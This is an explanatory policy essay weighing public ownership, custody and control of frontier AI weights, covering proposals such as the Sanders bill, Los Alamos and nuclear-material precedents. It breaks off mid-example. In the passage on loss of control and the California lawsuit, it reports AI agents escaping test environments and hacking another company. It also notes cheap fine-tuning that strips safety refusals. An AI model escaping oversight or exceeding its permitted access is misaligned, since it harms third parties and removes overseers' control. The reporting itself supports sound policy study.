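# Would public ownership of frontier model weights improve safety?

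## Model weights, who holds them, and what would count as safer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights, a modest amount of code and enough chips can run the model. Private companies hold nearly all frontier weights today. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have a state own, hold or partly control the most capable models. Whether this would make those models safer depends largely on the properties of weights.

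### What weights are

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, applies a small fixed adjustment, and passes the result to the next layer. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total before the adjustment is −2. Training is the search for good weights. The developer's software feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

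Most of this work happens in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Post-training then adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions but refuses dangerous ones.

Training a model produces a file of weights. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per weight. That fits on a portable hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

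*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, compares weights with a model's other ingredients to explain why it singles them out for protection. The code that defines the network's layout is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it anyway. Training data comes largely from public sources or commercial sellers, so a developer seldom has exclusive access to it. Chips are physical objects that a state can count or seize, and each can be in only one place at a time. Weights are as expensive as the chips and nearly as portable as the code. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Someone who obtains the weights avoids the training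 cost and pays only to run the model, but also needs the network's layout, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

Know-how is a separate asset from the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that a company can gather its weights onto a few guarded servers, while its techniques are spread across documents, chat messages and people's heads. They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years. So whoever takes over a set of weights gets a model fixed at one point in time, and its performance becomes easier for others to match.

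Nobody can recall model weights once others have downloaded them. Hosting sites can delete the file, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and post it elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have "no undo button". Licences are a poor substitute for recall. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

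A holder can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model. Its refusals of dangerous requests depend on the same weights as its other abilities, so a little further training, or fine-tuning, can change them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that one team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, and another got a similar result with roughly a hundred examples. Developers have since tried to build models that resist such tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes recent studies that reversed those protections with fewer than 100 examples.

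The $200 figure does not apply directly to frontier models, because that Llama model had 70 billion weights, a fortieth of Kimi K3's count. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes so much hardware and skill that the danger comes mostly from well-resourced actors. This seems right, but they also note that one such actor can strip a model's safeguards once and pass the result to everybody else.

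All of this applies to lawful holders of the weights as well as to people who steal or download them. A company can make a version of its own model that doesn't refuse requests whenever it likes, and a ministry that held the weights could do the same.

### Who holds them in December 2026

A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold the most capable models. They keep the weights closed, so customers send requests over the internet and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, limit or cut off a customer, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine.

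Even when a model is closed, its developer may not be the only company holding the weights. Google has its own data centers, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so their weights are often stored in another firm's data center. A state taking over a developer's weights would therefore have to deal with the cloud company too. It also couldn't rely on the public list of products to identify every model, since companies run some models internally that, as Bengio and colleagues observe, outsiders know very little about.

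Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Moonshot put its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the hosting site Hugging Face in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI also publish models. American companies do too, though less often at the frontier. Meta has published its Llama series, and OpenAI published two smaller models in 2025. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

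A developer's last real chance to act on a published model comes before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights. This approach has some support. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data held up against malicious retraining ten times better than defenses added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

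A change of owner can therefore affect the safety only of weights that are still closed and of future models. If a government bought Moonshot outright, it would gain no control over the copies of K3.1 Pro already in circulation.

### Four meanings of "safer"

People who argue about public ownership often worry about different dangers, and a policy that reduces one may have no effect on another. Four outcomes should therefore be assessed separately: fewer thefts of weights, less misuse by outsiders, a lower risk that a model acts against its overseers' intentions, and less abuse by whoever holds the model.

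Theft means obtaining the weights against the holder's will, for example by hacking or by bribing an employee. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place and the victim may not notice. Theft is treated separately here because a thief gets the most capable models, can remove their safeguards, and has no customers, regulators or reputation to worry about.

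Harmful use by outsiders includes the customer who tricks a hosted model into helping with a crime and the stranger who downloads an open model and retrains it for harmful purposes. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed a report on its *Open-weight models* page describing a test by researchers. GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. A criminal with the same model would not need anyone's permission to repeat the test.

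A model can act against its overseers' intentions even when nobody has stolen it or is trying to misuse it. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, which had announced the attack days earlier (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Associated Press). *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes escapes from internal testing at both companies. In these cases the lawful holder of the weights was running the model deliberately, so better protection against theft would have made no difference. It is also unclear whether publishing weights makes this risk worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that it does. Z.AI, which publishes its weights,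 co-wrote that framework and has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion holds until somebody produces such evidence.

A change of owner most directly affects the risk that the holder will abuse the model. A company might use it to manipulate customers or shut out competitors, and a government might use it against its opponents. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that help a state make sense of vast streams of data could also serve surveillance and social control. Every control that makes outside misuse easier to stop also gives the holder a little more power over everyone else. For example, a host that can see what users ask and cut off dangerous users can also read journalists' requests and cut off its critics.

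Racing, in which developers cut safety work or refuse to delay for fear that a rival will get ahead, contributes to the first three outcomes. Weaker server security makes theft easier, weaker filters let more misuse through, and shorter testing leaves more strange behavior undiscovered. Counting racing as a fifth outcome would therefore count the same harms twice. Suppose two companies are level, and one considers spending six weeks on tests and stronger server security. If the other does not wait, the careful company falls six weeks behind and the public gets perhaps half the benefit, since the rival's model is as risky as before. Each company is therefore tempted to skip the delay, even if both would prefer that both waited. Racing is less closely linked to abuse by the holder, and reducing it may even increase that risk. A state that merged the leading developers would end the race among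 them, but would also leave their users with nowhere else to go.

A single measure can improve some safety outcomes and worsen others. Keeping the weights in a secret, isolated facility, with access limited to a small number of vetted staff, makes theft much harder. But it also prevents outside researchers from examining the model, and Tse and colleagues explain that some research into how models work, and into whether they behave as intended, requires direct access to the weights. Flaws that an outsider would have found may go unnoticed, and so may misuse by the people inside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the strictest protection for know-how would involve shielded and compartmented buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and on whom they may talk to. They add that companies might not manage some of this without government help. That is a real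 argument for involving the state, but these measures would also leave very few people able to raise an alarm.

### Compared with what

Public ownership should be compared with well-regulated private companies, since the choice is not only between public ownership and private companies without rules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious theft is 20% with no rules, 8% when a regulator enforces strict security standards on a private company, and 7% under state ownership. Public ownership then cuts the risk by 13 percentage points compared with no rules, but 12 of those points come from better security, which a regulator can require without buying anything. Ownership itself reduces the risk by only one point, which has to be weighed against its effects on the other three outcomes.

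Some laws already apply to private holders. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly unsafe testing. The suit cites the Hugging Face intrusion and claims that OpenAI's agents had escaped control more than 80 times. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Still, a comparison with public ownership should not credit private holders for unenforced rules. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most such measures remained voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to make them legally required.

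Regulated private ownership can mean either the patchy regulation that exists now or a stricter version that a legislature could enact. The stricter version is the fairer comparison with nationalization, the compulsory transfer of a company or its assets to the state. A government with the votes and the money to take over a frontier developer could very probably also pass a demanding licensing law and pay for inspectors. If it could not make private companies obey that law, it is unclear why it would do better at running the laboratory itself.

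## Ownership, custody, control and access: what the proposals would transfer

"Public ownership" covers proposals that would do very different things. Some would give the government shares in a company but leave its weights on the same servers. Others would move the servers to a government-secured site but leave the company's legal rights unchanged. A proposal can reduce theft, misuse, loss of control or abuse by whoever holds the weights only through the powers it transfers, so those powers need separate names.

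### Four things a state could acquire

Ownership is legal title to the weights, or to a share of the company that holds that title. Custody is physical and technical possession of the weights, including responsibility for guarding them. Control is the power to decide how developers train, change and release a model, and who may use it, regardless of who owns the model. Access is permission to run or test a model without holding its weights or directing its development.

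Commercial arrangements already split ownership, custody, control and access among different parties. When OpenAI runs a model in a rented data center, OpenAI owns and controls the model, the cloud company shares custody, and customers have access.

If a government bought shares in an AI company, the company would still own the model weights. The government would get votes and a claim on the profits. Even with half the shares, it would have to persuade the board to hand over a copy of the weights, or pass a law requiring the company to do so.

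Regulators and owners have different degrees of control over a company. A regulator that can forbid a release can stop a dangerous model from being released, and can use the threat of a ban to demand more tests. It has much less influence over what the company's researchers work on, or how much computing goes to safety. An owner who appoints the managers can decide both. This is probably the best reason to think ownership could add something to regulation.

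Still, a government can exercise a great deal of control over a company without owning shares in it. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model because the Trump administration asked it to, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models after the government ordered it to keep the technology away from foreign nationals. The government lifted those curbs at the end of the month. It owned no part of either company, yet both changed their plans within days. However, the Anthropic order was about who could use the models, and it does not show whether a government would use the same power to make a company test for longer.

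### Los Alamos: custody without ownership

Los Alamos National Laboratory designs nuclear weapons for the US government. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put o1 or another of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network and was running o3 on it by August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The uses include studying how plutonium ages and working on guardrails against biological threats (National Nuclear Security Administration, *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025).

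None of these announcements mentions weights or legal title, but Venado must hold a copy of the weights, because it could not run the model without them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI sold its rights. The natural reading is that the government has custody of a copy, OpenAI still owns that copy, and scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have access. "The government" is a simplification, because a private contractor, Triad National Security, runs Los Alamos on the government's behalf.

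It is harder to say who controls this copy. The contract presumably limits what the laboratory may do with it, but the laboratory's staff could still fine-tune the model or remove its refusals, and OpenAI could not detect this from outside or switch the copy off. Whoever has custody of a copy therefore has practical control over it, restrained only by the contract and their own honesty.

Some people see this as an advantage. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policies, finances or cleared staff. The argument concerns open-weight models, but it applies equally to a licensed copy on a government machine. This independence is good for safety if a hospital or a power grid relies on the model, because a vendor that goes bankrupt can't take it away. But custody also lets the government ignore the vendor's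 usage policy, which is one of the few outside limits on what a government does with a model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such limits.

The Los Alamos arrangement also gave the government much less than a takeover would. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's main AI chips, far fewer than frontier training takes. The laboratory can run o3 and could probably adapt it, but it could not train a successor, and o3 is now well behind OpenAI's best. The government gained no say over the copies that OpenAI runs for everybody else. The deal also created one more copy to protect from theft, although stealing from a classified network is very likely hard.

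### Fissile material: ownership without custody

American nuclear law once created the reverse arrangement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the sole owner of all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to hold and process this material under license, but the government still owned it. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act ended sole state ownership in August 1964, though companies continued to work with government-owned uranium under contracts and leases for years afterwards.

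One of them was the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which made nuclear fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 AEC inspectors compared the uranium the plant had received with what it had shipped, what it still had and its known losses. Roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, remained unexplained. Nobody has established where it all went, and prosecutors never charged anyone. Some US officials came to suspect that Israel had obtained it for a weapons program. Others thought it had stuck to the pipes and floors or left with the waste, and cleanup crews did later recover some at the site.

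The AEC had relied largely on financial liability to protect the uranium it owned, assuming that companies would be careful if they had to pay for what they lost. NUMEC did pay, but the price reflected the cost of producing the uranium, which has little to do with the damage a bomb made from it could cause. After the loss, the AEC appointed an outside panel on safeguards under Ralph Lumb, which reported in 1967, and set up a separate safeguards office the same year. The AEC tightened accounting and inspection, and in the following years added requirements for guards, barriers and alarms.

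So the government's title did very little to keep the uranium safe. The later improvements came from duties placed on whoever held the material, whether or not they owned it. Title did make it easier for the AEC to write strict terms into its contracts, but the AEC made little use of that advantage for almost two decades.

Weights are harder to safeguard than uranium because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Inspectors noticed the shortage at Apollo because uranium that leaves a plant reduces the stock they measure. A state that owned a private laboratory's weights and relied on audits, as the AEC did, might never discover a theft.

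### Proposals that would transfer shares

The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving the government 50% of each company. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, because 50 new shares would give the government only a third of the total. An investor who held 10 of the original 100 shares would go from owning 10% of the company to 5%.

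The tax would apply to companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and also to those that run AI data centers, make AI chips or build advanced robots. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would first have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days.

A seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the government's shares and name as many directors as those shares allow. The directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need some private support to pass one of its own. The bill transfers half the ownership and a good deal of control. It has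 no provision on custody, so the weights would stay with the company and its cloud provider. The commission could improve the weights' security only by getting the board to spend money on it.

It is unclear how much safety expertise the commission would have. A summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes one of the seven seats as representing "AI safety expertise", but the bill itself requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems. Someone who had led sales strategy for a chatbot could plausibly qualify if they had left the company at least two years earlier. A separate seat represents public safety or national security interests, and its holder need not know anything about AI.

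An owner of half of every leading developer would be unusually well placed to curb racing by making them all pause together. But the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates their "competitive conduct". A court might decide that a joint six-week delay for safety tests doesn't count. If it decided otherwise, the commission couldn't use its votes to coordinate such a pause, which is where common ownership would help most. The American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that directors with identical goals on every board would coordinate anyway, and that nobody could enforce the ban. Both concerns are reasonable, and a clearer exception for safety measures would address the first.

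Most of Sen. Bernie Sanders's argument for public ownership, and most of his bill's findings, are about who should get the money. His office values the government's half of the companies at $7 trillion, and the proposed fund would pay out 5% of its value every year, which comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Sanders also cares about safety. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* mentions a "very real fear" that AI smarter than humans could come to function independently, and says the government should be able to block harmful decisions. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* quotes him as saying that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

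Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so a government that wants revenue has to sell shares and gradually lose its stake. To avoid this, the Sanders bill provides that payouts shall not require any sale. But if the companies paid the money as dividends, private shareholders would receive the same amount per share, and the total would be about $700 billion a year. By comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A commission under pressure to fund the payouts would have a strong reason to want its companies to increase their earnings quickly.

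Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, though the broader idea of sharing AI profits has supporters in both parties and in the industry.

In July 2026 Reuters relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed a much smaller transfer, giving the government 5% of its shares, and had suggested that other American developers do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the purpose is to let Americans share in AI's future gains. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggest other motives, such as winning government contracts or the president's friendship. President Trump has also talked about voluntary stakes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that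 even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that such a stake would give the government a financial interest in the company's growth.

A 5% shareholder has very little control unless it negotiates special rights, so the OpenAI stake would do almost nothing for safety. It might make safety worse if the government became reluctant to damage its own investment.

Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar, would fix this with a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions regardless of the share's value. Britain used golden shares when it privatized utilities. The United States has one in US Steel, obtained as a condition of approving Nippon Steel's purchase of the company (IANS, *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies*, 2026). Avi-Yonah is criticizing the plan by the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz on which Sanders based the bill. That plan would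 give the public ordinary shares with limited governance rights, but Avi-Yonah thinks regulatory power is the main benefit of a public stake and needs stronger tools. This is persuasive about control, but it weakens the safety case for taking half the company. If a veto over dangerous releases makes models safer, the government could get one through a single share or a statute.

### Proposals that would transfer whole companies

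In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership, but only if the companies fail financially. They would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The part that runs the models would become a locally or regionally owned utility, like a water company. They point to countries that already have public AI laboratories, including Switzerland, which produced the Apertus model.

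Schneier and Sanders mainly want AI that serves the public instead of investors. They raise safety chiefly because they think the profit motive corrupted two companies that had promised to be careful. Their plan is weak on custody, because if many regional utilities are to run the models, each needs the weights and is another place to steal them from. They could answer that a few national data centers would be enough. They also want the most important models to be "open". If that means publishing the weights, guarding them would be pointless, and the controls that depend on hosting would be lost too.

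In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026), a national security journalist, calls for nationalization without waiting for a market failure. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not hold, with people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives at stake. Three days later, on November 2, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) answered readers who had taken the column for a plan to rescue investors. Its subtitle offers the owners $20 and bus fare. This is the most complete nationalization among the proposals, since title, custody and control would all transfer at once. Ackerman also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but confiscation would bring the models closer to that state unless the same law kept the military and the intelligence agencies away from them.

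Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a similar case more calmly in May 2026. On the DBS podcast episode *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, Baig asks whether to nationalize AI or at least have the public sector hold a substantial part of its equity. They give public safety as their first reason, followed by strategic importance and fairness. They compare AI with nuclear technology, which states control tightly because it can produce both electricity and bombs.

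*Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) objects to comparing AI with nuclear technology because a state can fence a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops. This is right about open-weight models but overstated for closed frontier models, where Khanna grants that the comparison has some merit. Khanna would restrict the debate to companies that train frontier models, leaving out chipmakers and the thousands of firms that build applications, which seems sensible if safety is the goal. The Sanders bill sets its scope by where the money is, so it also taxes chipmakers and robot builders.

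### Proposals that would transfer control or custody

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of the race to build superintelligence, much as it ran the Manhattan Project. The government would bring the work into secure facilities and put it under a chain of command. Aschenbrenner's main reasons were to stop China from stealing the weights and to keep a decisive military technology out of private hands. The companies might keep their shareholders and work as something like defense contractors or partners in a joint venture. This arrangement depends far more on the government having custody and control of the weights than on it holding legal title to them.

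Others expected a more gradual process, which has been called "soft nationalization" since 2024. They expected the government to add powers one at a time as its security worries grew. It might vet employees and customers, set standards for guarding weights, put officials on company boards or limit large training runs, and it would take over a company outright only as a last resort. People can make this forecast without thinking the result would be good. Skeptics reply that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would go further despite the cost and legal difficulty. In June 2026 the government influenced two companies' releases without owning any shares, which so far fits the gradual account fairly well.

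The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. One of the program's eight tasks would be to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. Congress would receive these options but would have to pass another law to use any of them, so calling the Act a nationalization bill, as people sometimes do, greatly overstates it.

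A less noticed clause, with more immediate effect, would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to give the energy secretary whatever the program needs, on request. The bill lists model weights among the examples. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The Department of Energy could thus gain custody of copies of every leading American model without any change in ownership. The bill calls for classified testing but sets no standard for guarding those copies. They would help the government find flaws that a company had missed or hidden, but they would also be a new target for thieves and foreign spies, and a badly behaved administration could misuse them.

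| Proposal | Ownership | Custody | Control | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill, June 2026 | Half of each company | Stays with the company | Shared, with a strong veto | Sharing wealth; public safety is one of five goals |
| OpenAI stake, as Reuters reported | 5% | Stays with the company | Very little | Sharing wealth |
| Avi-Yonah's golden share | A token share is enough | Stays with the company | Veto over named decisions | Regulation |
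| Schneier and Sanders | Whole company, if it fails | Public laboratories and utilities | Full | Public benefit |
| Ackerman | Whole company, by confiscation | State | Full | Safety and ending private power |
| Baig and Annett | All or a substantial part | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Safety, strategy and fairness |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Not essential | Secure government facilities | Government command | National security and safety |
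| Soft nationalization | Usually none | Usually company, under state rules | Grows step by step | National security |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | None | Copies go to the state on request | Power to bar releases | Safety testing |

The proposals to transfer shares are mostly about wealth, because a share is mainly a claim on profits. Proposals concerned mainly with dangerous models tend to involve custody or control, and several would not transfer title at all. Ackerman, Baig and Annett are the exceptions, since they want ownership partly for safety. They need to explain what title would add to custody and control.

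### Legal routes in the United States

The simplest route is to buy shares from a willing company. The federal government has done this often since 2025, including an $8.9 billion investment in Intel (IANS) and $2 billion in stakes across nine quantum-computing companies (Avi-Yonah). But at the valuations Sanders's office uses, a 50% stake in the leading AI companies would cost $7 trillion. A gift like the one OpenAI discussed would cost the government nothing, but it is hard to call it entirely voluntary. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute, note that the government awards these companies contracts, investigates them for antitrust violations and influences whether they can build data centers. They add that the existing equity deals went ahead without clear government-wide statutory authority.

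If a company won't sell, the government can take its property, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means market value. Ackerman's $20 and bus fare would not meet that standard. The Sanders bill calls the transfer a tax to try to avoid this requirement. Huddleston and DeHaven cite their colleague Ilya Somin, who calls the plan an obvious case of confiscation whatever its label. The outcome is less certain than Somin suggests, because courts have rarely treated a tax as a taking. However, they have never had to rule on a tax payable in half a company's shares. The Congressional Research Service says only that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality.

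Taking a copy of the weights could also raise an issue under the Takings Clause. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Clause, and closed weights are very probably trade secrets. But the Court also held that a company has no takings claim when it hands over data in return for a license, already knowing how the government may use it. A law that made sharing the weights a clear condition of releasing future models would therefore be easier to defend against a takings claim than a sudden demand for the weights of existing models.

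The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president some control over companies without transferring title to them or their weights. For national defense, the president can require companies to put government contracts ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that the president had no authority to do so without Congress. A lasting nationalization of a frontier developer would almost certainly need a new law and a very large sum of money.

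### The argument for ownership in seven premises

Suppose that Congress found both. Whether the result would be safer than well-regulated private companies depends on a chain of claims that supporters of public ownership seldom set out in full. Public ownership improves safety if:

1. the public owner wants more safety than a private owner would;
2. it runs dangerous systems more safely in practice;
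3. it stays subject to independent checks;
4. it guards the weights better;
5. it does not misuse the models itself;
6. it stays capable enough to remain at or near the frontier;
7. other countries do not react in ways that cancel the gain.

Wanting safety and achieving it are separate premises because a ministry could want careful testing and still do it badly. Independent checks matter because governments change and even a well-meaning laboratory overlooks its own mistakes. The list includes self-restraint as well as security because the holder could abuse weights that are well protected from theft. Capability is on the list because a public laboratory two years behind would be running safe models while somebody else ran the dangerous ones. Foreign reactions could have a similar effect, for example if a rival state saw an American takeover as a military program and cut its own safety work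 to catch up.

These premises depend on different powers. Guarding the weights requires custody, or at least the authority to set rules for whoever has it. Careful testing requires control over the people who train and run the model. Legal title matters mainly through its effect on the owner's motives, which could improve if private investors were removed or worsen if the state came to depend on AI profits. So the argument gives little support to a proposal like the OpenAI stake, even if every premise is true of full nationalization.

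The seven premises should be weighed together, because they are connected and a shortfall on one can be worth accepting for a large gain on another. Strong independent checks, for instance, make misuse less likely, and slightly slower progress may be acceptable in return for far better security. Treating the premises as independent requirements would make the case look hopeless, since even if each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all seven being true would be only 21%. The premises about misuse and capability leave less room for trade-offs, since a state that turned its models against its citizens, or no longer had the most dangerous models, would lose most of the benefits expected from the other premises.

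Even if all seven hold, a state needs ownership only if rules for private companies cannot do as well.

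## Would a public owner want more safety than a private one?

The first of the seven premises is that a public owner would want more safety than a regulated company would. Otherwise, public ownership could hardly make models safer. The usual argument for this premise has three parts. A developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster, so it takes more risk than the public would choose. Contracts and regulations can't fully correct this, because nobody can write down in advance every choice that affects safety. A public owner would make the choices left unspecified and would count the harm to everybody. Economists have worked through the first two parts in some detail, but the third is usually just assumed.

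### Harm the developer doesn't pay for

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion can save $1 billion by skipping a round of tests, and that skipping them adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the public would want the tests. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, and its shareholders do better if it skips the tests. Lawsuits and insurance can correct this for ordinary accidents, which a rich company can pay for, but they work worst for very large ones.

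A regulator could require the tests, but safety also depends on thousands of smaller choices, such as how long an engineer studies an odd result before calling it noise, or whether a training run stops when a monitor goes off at 3 a.m. and nobody senior is awake. Economists call the authority to make the choices that contracts and rules leave open "residual control rights", and the owner normally has them.

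Regulators also know less than the companies do. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) study a regulator who must decide whether to approve an innovation when only the firms developing it know what harm it could do. They show that competition between the firms makes it harder for the regulator to get this information. As the number of firms grows, the regulator becomes less likely to approve the innovation, so the public can lose useful products. A public owner would at least have the right to inspect its own laboratory, though the laboratory's managers might still withhold bad news.

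### What each owner's manager would choose

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built the standard model of this problem with prisons in mind. A government can run a prison itself or pay a company to do it, but it can't write a contract that specifies exactly when a guard may use force. They note that the same analysis covers a regulated company, because a regulation is also an incomplete contract.

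In the model, one manager runs the facility. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after expenses. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. If quality means safety, e goes into finding ways to get by with fewer tests or cheaper security, and i goes into research on better safeguards. The government and the manager can both see the results, but neither could prove them in court, so a contract written in advance cannot reward them. The two sides bargain afterwards and split any gains equally.

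Ideally for society, the manager would continue each kind of effort until one more unit adds as much value as it costs. This means c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where c′(e) is the extra saving from one more unit of effort e, and b′(e) and β′(i) are defined similarly.

A private manager owns the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone. The manager keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm, so they cut costs too much, setting c′(e) = 1. The government pays for safety improvements only after a negotiation in which the manager gets half the value, so the manager does too little safety research, setting β′(i)/2 = 1.

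A public manager needs the government's consent to cut costs or introduce improvements. The government counts the harm from cost cuts, so the two sides bargain over the savings minus the harm, c(e) − b(e), instead of the savings c(e) alone. But the government could replace the manager and still use some of the ideas. Hart and colleagues write λ for the share of the gains that would be lost without this manager, so λ is 1 if the manager is irreplaceable and 0 if fully replaceable. The manager gets half of that share, and so chooses e and i to satisfy (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1. As a result, a public manager cuts few corners but also invents little.

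To compare the two errors in an example, let c = 4√e, b = θ√e, β = 4√i and λ = 1/2. A higher θ makes the cost cuts more harmful. Each dollar saved does 25 cents of harm at θ = 1 and a full dollar of harm at θ = 4.

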